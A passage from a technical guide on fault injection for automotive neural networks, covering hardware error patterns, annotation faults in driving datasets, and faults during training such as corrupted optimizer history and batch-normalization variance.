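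| Location or type of flip-flop | Share of flip-flops | Faulty activations in a convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Input, before the on-chip buffer | 2.5% | All that use the input |
| Weight, before the on-chip buffer | 4.8% | All in one feature map |
| Input, after the buffer | 16.2% | 16, at the same position in consecutive maps |
| Weight, after the buffer | 21.6% | Up to 16 in one row of one map |
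| Partial sum or output | 37.9% | One |
| Local control | 5.7% | One, with a random value |
| Global control | 11.3% | Many or all; the method assumes a system failure |

The tester then injects each pattern in software. For a faulty input or weight, the software flips one bit of the value and recomputes the affected activations with the changed value. To get the result for the chip, the tester weights each group's results by the group's share of the flip-flops and by how often those flip-flops are in use.

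He et al. compared their predictions with 60,000 RTL injections into six individual network layers. About 10,000 faults had a visible effect. In all 8,262 data-path cases, the prediction matched the positions and values of the faulty activations. In the 138 local-control cases, it matched the position but not the value, which the method draws at random. About 9.5% of the global-control faults were masked, so the assumption that they always cause a failure is slightly pessimistic.

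This is strong evidence for NVDLA. Tonetto and colleagues note that nobody has validated the method on systolic arrays, although He and colleagues explain how to apply it to one. For a car's accelerator, the tester would at least have to derive a new table and, if the manufacturer provides the design, check a sample of the table against RTL.

FIdelity ran more than 10,000 times as fast as RTL simulation. When He and colleagues instead flipped single bits in software-visible values, they estimated a failure rate up to 25 times lower than FIdelity's. Part of that gap probably comes from faults in global control, which simple bit flips don't model. Both estimates came from software methods, because estimating the failure rate with RTL simulation alone would have taken more than 100 million processor hours.

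### Error patterns from a low-level campaign

Error simulation skips the fault and injects the errors that it would cause. Bolchini and colleagues collected these errors with SASSIFI. They took 11 operations from YOLOv3, such as convolution and addition, ran each one alone on a graphics processor, and flipped single bits in its registers and memory. The 360,000 injections produced 137,004 corrupted outputs, which the team sorted by the number, size and position of the wrong values. In convolutions, the positions formed a few recurring patterns:

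| Pattern | Corrupted activations | Share in three convolutions |
|---|---|---|
| Single point | One | 41–51% |
| Same row | Several in one row of one feature map | 12–19% |
| Bullet wake | The same position in several or all maps | 21–33% |
| Shattered glass | A bullet wake that also spreads along a row in one or more maps | 12–16% |
| Irregular | No regular shape | Under 2% |

Two of these shapes also follow from the analysis of NVDLA, a very different chip, where a faulty input produces a bullet wake and a faulty weight produces a partly corrupted row. This suggests that the patterns come from how hardware reuses values in a convolution, though their frequencies will differ between chips.

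The column errors that other studies report can be bullet wakes under another name. Software often computes a convolution as a matrix multiplication, for example with one row per feature map and one column per image position. In this layout, a corrupted column is a bullet wake in the feature maps.

Bolchini and colleagues built the regular patterns into their tool, CLASSES, as functions that corrupt the output of TensorFlow operations, and left out the irregular ones. They then compared CLASSES with SASSIFI on YOLOv3, and in 98.72% of cases the two tools' results matched on whether the output was usable. An output counted as usable if it listed the same objects as the golden run. The comparison ignored the objects' positions, which a test for lane centering would have to include.

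The team also tested the patterns on the same list of faults it had derived them from, so the comparison doesn't show how well the patterns predict new cases. High agreement is easy to reach if most outputs are usable, so a better measure would be how often the two methods agree on the unusable ones. The reference method, SASSIFI, injected only single-bit flips, so any error that a scheduler fault would cause is missing from both sides of the comparison.

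CLASSES was about six times as fast as SASSIFI, even though the team had limited SASSIFI to the corrupted operation and run the rest of the network at full speed. It was also 44 and 63 times as fast as TensorFI on two small classifiers, in large part because TensorFI's copied operations are written in Python and do not use the graphics processor. TensorFI could not run YOLOv3 because it lacked some of the operations. A hook-based tool such as MRFI does not have TensorFI's speed limitation, so the main advantage of error simulation today is the realism of its errors.

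### Software injection compared with the beam

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested YOLOv3 on the same model of graphics processor both in the beam and with NVBitFI. They called a silent error critical if it changed which objects the network detected or how it classified them. In the beam, 21% of silent errors were critical in the 16-bit format and 27% in the 32-bit format.

With NVBitFI, they injected 2,000 faults for each of four fault models: a single-bit flip, one random value, a warp of random values and a warp of zeros. The four models combined came close to the beam result, but single-bit flips alone did not. The combination produced 3.53 times as many critical errors as single-bit flips in the 16-bit format and 8.66 times as many in the 32-bit format.

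Tests on matrix multiplication help explain the gap. A single-bit flip in an instruction's result always corrupted one element of the output matrix, while most silent errors in the beam tests corrupted several. The most worrying errors corrupted a rectangular block, which happens when a fault disturbs the scheduling of many threads. Warp-wide injections reproduced these rectangles in at least 95% of cases when the multiplication used ordinary instructions.

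The close match for the combination is weaker evidence. To limit the number of injections, the team used only images that had already led to critical errors in the beam. These images are probably more sensitive than average, which would raise the software result. The combination also included all four fault models in equal numbers, though neutrons may not produce them equally often. Different proportions would have changed the total, because a warp of random values was far more harmful than a warp of zeros.

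In the 32-bit format, setting a warp's values to zero changed YOLOv3's output in only 4.0% of injections. But a warp covers 32 values, and many control faults in the gate-level study by Tung and colleagues corrupted far more.

The comparison also leaves out crashes and absolute rates. Injection starts from a fault that has already happened, so it can't measure how often faults happen. The tester needs beam data or the manufacturer's figures for that.

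For a driver assistance system, a sensible plan is to run most injections in the software framework, because only fast methods can supply enough runs for a driving simulator. The plan would take the error patterns from a lower level and check a sample of the injections at that level.

| Question | Suitable level | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| How often does radiation make this chip crash or give wrong outputs? | Particle beam | Doesn't show where the fault occurred |
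| Which circuit causes the most harmful errors? | Gate-level or RTL simulation, if possible of the faulty part only | Needs the chip's design |
| What errors would an accelerator still in development produce? | FIdelity's analysis | Needs validation for each type of chip |
| How does a program on a graphics processor react to wrong instruction results? | NVBitFI or SASSIFI | Can only imitate faults in schedulers and buffers |
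| What happens if a bit flips in a stored weight? | Framework-level injection | Misses faults in computation |
| Which layers or number formats are most sensitive? | Framework-level injection | The ranking depends on the chosen fault model |
| How does the network respond to realistic groups of wrong activations over many images? | Error simulation | Needs patterns from a comparable chip |

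## Injecting faults into the training data

Wrong annotations can damage a network before it is installed in a car. If annotators fail to draw boxes around many of the pedestrians in the training images, the network may learn to treat pedestrians as background. Error-correcting memory does not correct this fault, because it preserves the weights exactly as training produced them.

### Golden and faulty models

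Injecting faults into training data takes six steps:

1. Take a dataset whose annotations people have checked, and divide it into training, validation and test images.
2. Copy the training images and their annotations, corrupt a fixed share of the copy with one type of fault, and log every change.
3. Train a golden model on the original and a faulty model on the copy, with the same architecture and settings.
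4. Test both models on the same clean test images.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices.
6. Compare the two groups of results, with a confidence interval for each.

In *Every human makes mistakes*, Michielsen (2024) corrupted training annotations for two object detectors, YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN. The training set held 75% of the images, and the share of corrupted annotations rose in steps of 10%, up to 50%. The validation images, which training programs use to decide when to stop, stayed clean. In a real project they would probably contain the same kinds of faults as the training images, so this set-up may make training look slightly more tolerant of faults than it is.

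The tester has to state whether the percentage of faulty data refers to images or annotations. In *Evaluating the Effect of Common Annotation Faults on Object Detection Techniques*, Chan, Gujarati and colleagues (2023) first injected one fault into each of 10% of the images in a traffic dataset and found no significant effect. The dataset contained 83,609 annotations, so they had corrupted only 1.4% of them. They then corrupted 10% and 30% of all annotations instead.

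The repeats are necessary because two trainings on identical data produce different networks. The order of the images is random, for example, and often so are the starting values of some weights. In two of Michielsen's experiments, YOLOv8 models trained on clean data averaged 0.54 and 0.55 on the same accuracy scale. When Michielsen added small superfluous boxes, the averages ranged from 0.534 to 0.545. Michielsen interprets this as a beneficial, regularizing effect, but the range is hardly wider than the 0.01 gap between the two fault-free groups, so the results support only the weaker claim that these boxes did no measurable harm.

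If scores vary between trainings with a standard deviation *s*, the difference between the averages of *n* golden and *n* faulty models has a standard error of

*s* × √(2 / *n*)

Assuming *s* is 0.01, the standard error of the difference is 0.014 with one model of each kind and 0.003 with twenty of each. A drop of 0.01 could therefore easily be chance with one model of each kind, but would be fairly convincing with twenty. Chan and colleagues trained every configuration 20 times, which took a month of computation. Michielsen trained YOLOv8 three times per setting on the main dataset and every other combination only once. Each repeat should also corrupt a new random selection of annotations, since some selections do more damage than others.

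### Faults in labels and boxes

TF-DM (TensorFlow Data Mutator) is an injection tool for datasets in which each image has a single label. Chan, Narayanan and colleagues, in *Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data*, define three faults for it. In a dataset of *d* images with a fault share *a*:

- Mislabelling replaces the labels of *d* × *a* randomly chosen images with wrong ones.
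- Repetition adds second copies of *d* × *a* images, so that the network may fit those images too closely.
- Removal deletes *d* × *a* images, which can leave too few examples of a rare traffic sign.

Repeating more of the training images does not always do more harm, because repeating 10% of them biases training towards those images, whereas repeating 99% amounts to training on nearly everything twice. After training on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, with 30% of the labels wrong, the classifier AlexNet mistook a 70 km/h sign for a right-hand bend sign. A car that acted on this error could brake suddenly and veer right.

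The TF-DM study measures damage by Accuracy Delta, which is the share of test images the faulty model gets wrong among those the golden model classifies correctly. Two golden models trained from different seeds would also disagree on some images, so the tester should first calculate the Accuracy Delta between golden models and use that as the baseline.

Object detection needs more fault types because each image can contain many objects and each annotation has both a box and a class. ODFI (Object Detection Fault Injector), the tool from the 2023 study, covers five types. A superclass is a group of related classes, such as vehicles.

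| Annotation fault | What ODFI does | Possible consequence on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | Replaces the class with another | The car takes a bus for a truck and ignores the rules for bus lanes |
| Wrong superclass | Replaces the class with one from another superclass | The car takes a small object for a person and stops in a junction |
| Wrong box | Moves the box at random and shrinks it by 30% | The car avoids passing other cars even when it is safe |
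| Missing | Deletes the annotation | The car ignores an oncoming vehicle and hits it head-on |
| Redundant | Copies the annotation to a random position | The car takes a street light for a red traffic light and brakes at green |

The consequences are scenarios that Chan and colleagues considered plausible. They tested the detectors on images and did not drive a car with them.

Some of the five types overlap. A randomly chosen wrong class can belong to another superclass, so the first type includes some faults of the second. A box moved to a random place will often miss its object, which leaves one object without an annotation and one annotation without an object. Michielsen's version, which shifts the box and changes its width and height by about 10%, is closer to a careless annotator's mistakes. Neither tool covers lane lines, so someone testing a lane detector would have to write equivalent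 faults, such as deleting a line or shifting it sideways.

### Mean average precision and Object Precision Delta

The usual score for an object detector is mean average precision (mAP). A detection consists of a box, a class and a confidence value. It counts as a true positive if the class is right and the box's intersection over union (IoU) with the annotated box reaches a threshold, usually 0.5. Otherwise it counts as a false positive. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

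For each class, the evaluation program sorts the detections from highest to lowest confidence. At each rank, it calculates precision, the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall, the share of all annotated objects found so far. The class's average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve. The mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of these values over all classes and ranges from 0 to 1.

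Chan and colleagues give an example with two real cars and three detections of the class "car". The second detection is a false positive. Ordinary mAP doesn't distinguish between kinds of false positive, so they proposed Object Precision Delta (OPD), which multiplies each one by a weight *w*:

precision = TP / (TP + *w* × FP)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives so far. The weight is 2 if the predicted class is in the wrong superclass, 0.5 if it is the wrong class within the right superclass, and 1 for other false positives, such as a misplaced box with the right class.

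| Detection, by confidence | Recall | Precision, unweighted | Precision, wrong superclass | Precision, wrong class only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, correct | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.63, false | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.47, correct | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 4/5 |

Precision is 1 over the first half of the recall range and equals the value in the last row over the second half. The average precision for cars is therefore 0.83 unweighted, 0.75 if the false detection crosses superclasses, and 0.90 if it doesn't.

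On the traffic dataset, mislabelling 10% of the classes lowered the mAP of YOLOv3, a predecessor of YOLOv8, from 0.43 to 0.39 and its OPD from 0.49 to 0.34. The faulty model made mistakes such as confusing a person with a train, which mAP penalises no more than confusing a bus with a truck.

How much OPD drops depends on the chosen weights. In the car example, the average precision is 1/2 + 1/(2 + *w*), where *w* is the superclass weight, so raising *w* from 2 to 5 would lower it from 0.75 to 0.64. Chan and colleagues tried many combinations and chose 0.5 and 2 as a balance between ignoring minor confusions and ignoring the superclass. They did not base the weights on accident data. Because 0.5 is less than 1, OPD also penalises confusions within a superclass less than mAP does. It gives the same weight to mistaking a person for a train as to the reverse. The weights apply only to false positives,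 so a missed pedestrian is penalised no more than under mAP.

The two OPD scores may also not be comparable. By definition, OPD excludes whatever the golden model got wrong when it scores a faulty model. But the golden model's 0.49 covers the entire test set, and on the objects it detected correctly it should score close to 1. If the faulty model's 0.34 covers only those objects, subtracting it from 0.49 understates the damage. A tester who uses OPD should score both models on the same objects, fix the weights in advance, repeat the calculation with a few other weights, and report recall for pedestrians separately.

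### Results of the ODFI study

The 2023 study used two road datasets and a medical one. COCO-Traffic contains photographs, CARLA contains scenes from a driving simulator, and VinChest contains chest X-rays. YOLOv3 ran with two different backbones, MobileNet and the deeper DarkNet. It is a one-stage detector, which finds boxes and classes in a single step. Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector, which first proposes regions and then classifies them. Without injected faults, the models scored as follows:

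| Dataset | Training and test images | Objects per test image | mAP, YOLOv3 MobileNet | mAP, YOLOv3 DarkNet | mAP, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-Traffic | 11,544 and 2,887 | 7.2 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| CARLA | 1,600 and 264 | 1.4 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| VinChest | 3,296 and 1,098 | 5.4 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

OPD generally fell as the share of faults rose from 10% to 30%. All fault types except redundant boxes had a significant effect. Michielsen's results for YOLOv8 agree, except that precision fell when the boxes had to fit almost perfectly. In the thesis, Faster R-CNN was more sensitive to extra boxes, but each setting was run only once.

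Wrong boxes unexpectedly made the models confuse more superclasses, even though the fault changed only the boxes. With 10% wrong boxes in COCO-Traffic, the mAP of YOLOv3 MobileNet fell only from 0.44 to 0.43, but its OPD fell from 0.59 to 0.51. Chan and colleagues suspect that objects of one superclass tend to have boxes of similar size, so wrong sizes make it harder to tell, say, a traffic light from a vehicle. The network may also learn to associate a class with whatever lies beneath a randomly moved box.

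The study also concludes, on weak evidence, that one-stage detectors are more robust in crowded scenes. YOLOv3 MobileNet had a higher OPD than Faster R-CNN on COCO-Traffic, the most crowded dataset, but it already had the higher mAP there without faults. On VinChest, the second most crowded, Faster R-CNN had the highest OPD. A comparison of robustness should use each detector's drop in score relative to its own golden model. Michielsen made this comparison on everyday photographs. With half of the class labels wrong, YOLOv8 lost 12% of its score and Faster R-CNN lost 48%.

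Object size and the amount of data also affect how much performance drops. With half of the annotations missing, YOLOv8's performance fell by about 15% on the everyday photographs and about 30% on VisDrone, a set of aerial images full of small objects. Distant pedestrians also appear small in a car's camera image. Losses were often larger on a medical dataset of only 1,116 images, although Michielsen warns that the comparisons between datasets are based on single runs.

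### Errors in real driving datasets

ODFI injects the same share of every fault type, while real datasets contain them in very unequal numbers. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people annotate four well-known datasets again, including the street scenes of KITTI and Cityscapes. Annotators first marked every possible object with a point, others drew the boxes, and at least 11 people then judged the class of each object. Compared with the new annotations, the original ones contained these errors, as percentages of the number of original annotations:

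| Dataset and objects counted | Missing | Misaligned box | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, all objects | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| KITTI, clear objects at least 40 pixels high | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Cityscapes, all objects | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Cityscapes, clear objects at least 40 pixels high | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

The 57.4% includes objects in regions that KITTI's makers had marked "don't care" and deliberately left without boxes. A training program that skips those regions will not learn from the missing boxes. Among large, clear objects in KITTI, misaligned boxes were more common than missing ones. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of KITTI's pedestrians alone, found at least 18% of the annotations missing or inaccurate.

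Wrong classes were rare by comparison. When experts directly reviewed a sample of the original class labels, they found more errors, 2.4% in Cityscapes and 3.4% in KITTI, though the margins of error were wide. Mislabelling 10% of classes, as in the YOLOv3 example, is several times the error rate in these datasets by either estimate, but a 10% share of missing annotations is realistic.

The pattern of the errors may matter more than their number. ODFI and TF-DM choose their targets at random, so if 10% of truck labels are wrong, nine out of ten trucks of every kind still have the correct label. If annotators label every truck seen from behind as a bus, the overall error rate may also be 10%, but the training data contains no correct labels for that view. Similarly, lane lines drawn 20 centimetres too far left or right at random would largely average out over thousands of images, but if they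 were always drawn 20 centimetres too far left, the network would learn that offset and the car would follow it.

Real errors often have such a pattern. Penquitt and colleagues found that the missing objects were mainly small, partly hidden or tightly packed. Random deletion removes objects in proportion to how common they are in the dataset, including large, obvious cars, so it probably understates the harm to the detection of distant pedestrians. Chadwick and Newman (2019) came closer to a systematic fault in *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data*, where one of the fault types they tested on KITTI swaps the labels of classes that look alike.

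A better fault model is based on measured errors. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) estimates the errors of three-dimensional boxes in a few driving sequences and injects random errors of that size into the validation annotations of the Argoverse 2 dataset. The score of an unchanged detector fell by more than its lead over the next-best detector on that benchmark. The experiment shows how annotation faults distort a test, but it doesn't measure their effect on training. Drawing the errors at random also removes any pattern between neighbouring boxes. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), a study across several automotive organisations, describes the effect of annotation errors on system performance as insufficiently understood.

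The golden model is trained without injected faults, but errors already in the data still affect it. According to Penquitt and colleagues, the original Cityscapes annotations miss 11.1% of visible objects. Deleting another 10% of the annotations would raise that to 20%, so the experiment would compare 11% with 20%, not 0% with 10%. If the test annotations have the same gaps, a network also scores better when it misses the objects the annotators missed. The tester should therefore have several people annotate a sample again, estimate the rate and pattern of each type of error, and inject faults that follow the pattern. A second series with the same number of random faults would show how much the pattern matters.

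### Ensembles and other robust training methods

An ensemble runs several separately trained networks on each image and lets them vote. In the TF-DM study, seven classifiers voted on the German traffic signs:

| Training data | Accuracy of the ensemble | Accuracy of the best single network |
|---|---|---|
| No injected faults | 92.4% | 94.7% |
| 30% repeated | 92.0% | 93.2% |
| 30% removed | 88.3% | 86.4% |
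| 30% mislabelled | 91.6% | 89.0% |

Voting helped against removal and mislabelling but lowered accuracy on clean data by 2.3 percentage points. Chan and colleagues also report that the ensemble's Accuracy Delta was lower than or similar to that of each individual network. That comparison favours the ensemble, because the ensemble's score covers only images that all seven golden models classified correctly. One of those models was only 71.5% accurate, so the score excludes more than a quarter of the test images, presumably the harder ones.

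Disagreement within an ensemble can also serve as a warning. When half of the labels were wrong, four of the seven networks misread the 70 km/h sign, each as a different sign. A car could detect this disagreement and alert the driver. The warning depends on the networks making different mistakes, which is likely when the faults are random. If every truck seen from behind is labeled "bus", all seven will probably learn to make the same mistake. Neither study tested ensembles against systematic faults.

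For object detection, the ODFI study compared an ensemble of its three detectors with two methods applied to Faster R-CNN. The ensemble kept a box if most of the detectors found it. Its OPD was on average 34% higher than the individual models', and it was the most robust method overall. On CARLA, however, it did worse than Faster R-CNN alone, because the two weaker YOLOv3 models could outvote Faster R-CNN. An ensemble must also run several networks for each camera frame. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing one backbone between several heads to save time, but did not test this.

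The second method, OA-MIL, is a form of active learning that selects better annotations during training. It handled wrong classes, superclasses and boxes well, but not missing or redundant annotations. This is a serious weakness for driving data, where missing annotations are common.

Focal loss, the third method, changes how training measures mistakes. If *p* is the probability that the network gives to the annotated class, the loss is

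−0.5 × (1 − *p*)² × log *p*

The squared factor reduces the loss from examples that the network already classifies well to almost nothing, so training concentrates on the rest. In the ODFI study, focal loss worked better at 30% than at 10% faults and helped against missing annotations, but networks trained with it found fewer real objects, and the fault-free mAP on COCO-Traffic fell from 0.35 to 0.31. Focal loss can also concentrate training on mislabelled objects, because they look like difficult ones. Michielsen cites experiments by Adhikari and colleagues in which large numbers of inaccurate boxes harmed networks trained with focal loss more than those trained with the standard loss.

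Chadwick and Newman adapted co-teaching, in which two networks train together and each helps the other discard examples with a suspiciously high loss. *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025) applies a version of this to YOLO detectors that learn from machine-generated annotations. Such filtering has the opposite effect to focal loss, which gives hard examples more relative weight, and it can discard rare but correct examples as well as faulty ones.

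Correcting the data avoids these compromises, provided that someone can find the errors. In 2026, Penquitt and colleagues tested three specialised error-finding methods on real annotation errors. A simple alternative, which lists a detector's unmatched detections in order of confidence, beat all three on every dataset. At its best setting on Cityscapes, it still found only 44% of the errors, and 28% of its proposals were correct. Methods that had done well on injected errors performed poorly on real ones. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) trains its error finder on injected faults and reports better results than earlier methods on both simulated and real errors, but it was not among the three tested. *Datactive* (Yin, Feng and colleagues, 2024) trains separate classifiers on objects cut out of their background and on objects with the background included, then uses the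 results to rank suspicious boxes and image regions for a person to check. This avoids relying on a detector that has learned from the faulty annotations.

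## Injecting faults into the training run

Even with perfect annotations, training can produce a bad network if the hardware computes the weights incorrectly or the training program has a bug. To test for this, engineers leave the data unchanged, inject a fault during training, and compare the trained network with golden models.

### One training step

A training program works through the images in small batches. Each batch takes one step, which has four parts:

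1. In the forward pass, the network computes its activations and outputs for the batch.
2. The program computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the annotations.
3. In the backward pass, it works from the last layer to the first and computes a gradient for every weight. The gradient is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight grew.
4. The optimizer, the part of the program that updates the weights, uses the gradients to change each one slightly.

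Large training runs usually divide each batch among several devices. Each device has its own copy of the weights, and the devices average their gradients before the update.

A wrong activation in the forward pass distorts the loss and the gradients of one batch. A wrong loss can distort every gradient in that step. In the backward pass, each layer computes gradients for its weights and for its inputs. An error in an input gradient spreads to all earlier layers. An error in a weight gradient affects only that weight, and averaging the gradients over eight devices reduces the error to an eighth. A fault during the update changes the stored weight directly.

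Many of these errors disappear because the next step computes new gradients from the current weights. If a weight is slightly too large, later updates tend to correct it. Lasting damage usually requires an error in a value that the program carries over from one step to the next.

### How one wrong value lasts for thousands of steps

Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight. If *g* is the current gradient and *η* the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, Adam computes

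*m* = β₁ × *m*(old) + (1 − β₁) × *g*

*v* = β₂ × *v*(old) + (1 − β₂) × *g*²

new weight = old weight − *η* × *m* / √*v*

These formulas leave out a start-up correction and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Common settings are 0.9 for β₁ and 0.999 for β₂, so old gradients lose their influence on *m* quickly and on *v* slowly.

If a weight's gradient is steady at 0.01, *m* / √*v* is 1 and the weight moves by *η* per step. Suppose a fault then turns one gradient into 1,000. This raises *m* to about 100 and √*v* to about 32, and the weight moves by about 32*η* in the direction of the faulty gradient over the next few dozen steps. After 100 steps, *m* is nearly back to normal, but √*v* is still about 30, so the weight moves by only 0.0004*η* per step. The fault's contribution to √*v* takes about 16,000 steps to fall to 0.01. A faulty gradient ten times as large would add another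 4,600 steps.

If *g*² exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, *v* becomes infinite and Adam stops updating the weight. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reports that a single corrupted gradient stalled a language model's training in this way.

Batch normalization, a type of layer common in convolutional networks, also carries values forward. During training, it rescales activations using the mean and variance of the current batch. It also keeps a moving average of the variance for use after training:

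moving variance = *d* × moving variance(old) + (1 − *d*) × variance of the batch

The finished network in the car uses this moving variance. If it is far too large, the layer shrinks its activations almost to zero, even though training looked normal. A faulty value of 10¹⁸ takes about 390 steps to fall below 1 when *d* is 0.9, and about 4,100 when *d* is 0.99.

### He's study of faults during training

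*Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators* (He, 2023) extends FIdelity, the method for predicting faulty activations in the NVDLA accelerator, from inference to training. Each fault is still a flip in one flip-flop for one clock cycle. FIdelity counted faults in global control as failures, but training may recover from them, so the thesis adds specific error patterns for these faults, such as 16 outputs set to zero or written to the wrong place in memory. In a check against 40,000 RTL injections into global control, the hardware masked all but about 11,000 faults, and the predicted errors matched the RTL results for each of those.

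Each injection starts with a randomly chosen flip-flop and clock cycle. The software calculates which values in the current layer become wrong, corrupts them, and continues training until an error message appears or the run reaches a set limit, at most twice the length of a fault-free run. The campaign made more than 2.9 million injections and took over 490,000 node-hours, or about ten node-minutes per injection. The networks included several image classifiers, among them four versions of ResNet-18, and the object detector YOLOv3, which received more than 200,000 injections.

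Depending on the network and settings, 82.3% to 90.3% of the faults did not significantly change the final accuracy. Some of these faults still lowered it, mostly by less than 2% but occasionally by up to 6%, which could matter if the additional errors mainly affected pedestrians. In most of the runs, accuracy rose slightly. The thesis suggests that the faults acted as useful noise, but the same pattern would appear if the fault-free golden run happened to have slightly below-average accuracy.

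The remaining 9.7% to 17.7% ended in one of these outcomes, apart from hangs and slowdowns of the accelerator, which the software could not imitate:

| Outcome | What happens | Value found in all such cases |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate infinity or NaN | An invalid number appears in the same step or the next | – |
| Short-term infinity or NaN | An invalid number appears within two steps of the fault | Moving variance of 2.9 to 3.0 × 10³⁸ |
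| SlowDegrade | Training accuracy falls over 10 to 100 steps and stays low | Optimizer history of 3.6 × 10⁹ to 1.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| SharpSlowDegrade | The same, with a sudden drop at the start | Optimizer history of 2.7 × 10⁸ to 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| SharpDegrade | Training and test accuracy drop suddenly and stay low | Moving variance of 6.5 × 10¹⁶ to 1.2 × 10³⁸ |
| LowTestAccuracy | Training accuracy looks normal, but test accuracy falls | Moving variance of 7.3 × 10¹⁷ to 7.1 × 10³⁷ |

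The extreme values in the last column always appeared within one step of the fault. They are necessary for the outcome but not sufficient, since some runs recovered from them, especially when only a few values were wrong.

The choice of optimizer and layers determines which outcomes are possible. SlowDegrade and SharpSlowDegrade occurred only with optimizers that, like Adam, divide each update by a history of past gradients. SharpSlowDegrade also occurred only in networks without normalization layers, which shrink oversized activations in the forward pass. SharpDegrade occurred only with an optimizer that does not divide by this history, so a huge gradient could produce a huge weight.

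LowTestAccuracy appeared only in the ResNet-18 version with *d* at 0.99. The fault-free training took 1,960 steps and the longest faulty runs took 3,920. By the arithmetic above, a variance of 10¹⁸ had time to fade with *d* at 0.9 but not at 0.99, which explains the difference. A fault in the last few hundred steps could leave a bad variance in the finished network at either setting.

Flip-flops for the two highest exponent bits of computed values made up 5.5% of the total and accounted for 31.9% to 44.3% of the bad outcomes. Flip-flops associated with local control faults and two kinds of global control fault made up another 9.8% and accounted for 55.7% to 68.5% of the bad outcomes. A campaign that only flips bits in gradients would therefore miss the control faults behind most of the bad outcomes.

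### Detecting the fault and repeating two steps

He's detector compares the optimizer history and the moving variance with fixed limits after each step. For Adam, the limit on the history is

20 × √*n* / *b*

where *n* is the number of products added up to compute one gradient and *b* is the batch size. For YOLOv3, this gives 49.4, and the separate limit for the moving variance is 1.2 × 10⁸. If a value exceeds its limit, the program repeats the last two steps with the same images and random numbers. The change took 24 to 32 lines of code and slowed training by at most 0.025% on average when no alarm occurred.

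The derivation assumes normally distributed gradients and a classification loss, but a lane detector may use a different loss. Altenbernd and colleagues object that gradients in language models vary too much for such a limit. However, the smallest history value that led to a delayed failure was three million times the highest limit calculated for any of the networks. A tester could measure the largest value in several golden runs, set the limit at a thousand times that value, and still detect delayed failures. Such a limit would not detect small errors that repeat for a long time.

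The recovery method restores the earlier weights by reversing the last update, but rounding can make this fail. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 10²⁰ to a weight of 0.5 and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0 instead of 0.5. Adam's updates are normally far too small to cause this, but simpler optimizers can produce an update this large from a faulty gradient. Keeping a copy of the weights, optimizer history and moving averages from two steps earlier avoids the problem.

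The thesis also reports 102,800 injections of stuck-at faults, which stayed active until training ended. Only 4.8% to 6.7% of them caused invalid numbers or a sharp drop in accuracy, a smaller share than for the single-cycle flips. The smaller share does not mean that permanent faults are safer, because the stuck-at campaign covered only data wires, about 14% of all wires in the chip, and left out the control logic. In every case of SharpDegrade, the loss jumped within two steps, so a limit on the increase in loss was enough to detect it.

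### Training that finishes with a worse network

An infinity or NaN is the easiest failure to handle, because the training program can check for it. Many programs that train with 16-bit numbers skip the update when the loss is invalid and continue with the next batch. Faults that leave every number finite and the training curve plausible are more dangerous, because this check does not detect them.

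The most detailed evidence on these comes from language models. Tyagi and colleagues trained two small GPT-2 models 7,664 times with permanent or intermittent faults in one of 16 graphics processors. They measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. In 57% to 76% of the runs, it ended within 1% of the fault-free value, about the normal variation between runs. For the smaller model, the other runs depended strongly on the number format:

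| Format | Training crashed | Training finished, perplexity changed by more than 1% |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 16.7% | 11.0% |
| BF16 | 26.9% | 6.3% |
| FP8 (8-bit floating point) | 41.9% | 0.5% |

FP8 had the most crashes but almost no silent damage. In some FP16 runs that finished, perplexity was up to about 600% above normal. Skipping invalid updates reduced such cases but did not eliminate them.

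Faults that corrupted up to 1% of the steps had no measurable effect on perplexity, but faults that corrupted 5% or more caused damage. Perplexity does not always reflect changes in the network, however. In some runs, the loss matched the fault-free curve while the weights moved steadily away from those of the golden model.

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues found the same drift on real faulty hardware. They paired each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests with a healthy one. Both machines ran the same program in a fixed order of operations, which gives bit-for-bit identical results on healthy hardware, so every difference came from a fault. The error in the gradients at any single step was at most 5.1% of their overall size. During training from scratch, the loss was almost identical on all machines, but the weights drifted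 apart.

Drift in the weights does not prove harm, because training with a different random seed also gives different weights. When Ma and colleagues adapted an existing model to question-answering tasks, most of the models from faulty machines were about as accurate as the healthy one. Their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than those of a model trained with another seed did. On one machine, however, the loss jumped near the end of training, and the model got every test question wrong. The loss also jumped on two other machines, but earlier, and training recovered. Tyagi and colleagues found lower scores on two language tests even in models with near-normal perplexity. One precaution for a pedestrian detector is to test the finished network separately on small, distant and partly hidden pedestrians and compare the results with the spread among several golden models.

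### Which results apply to convolutional networks

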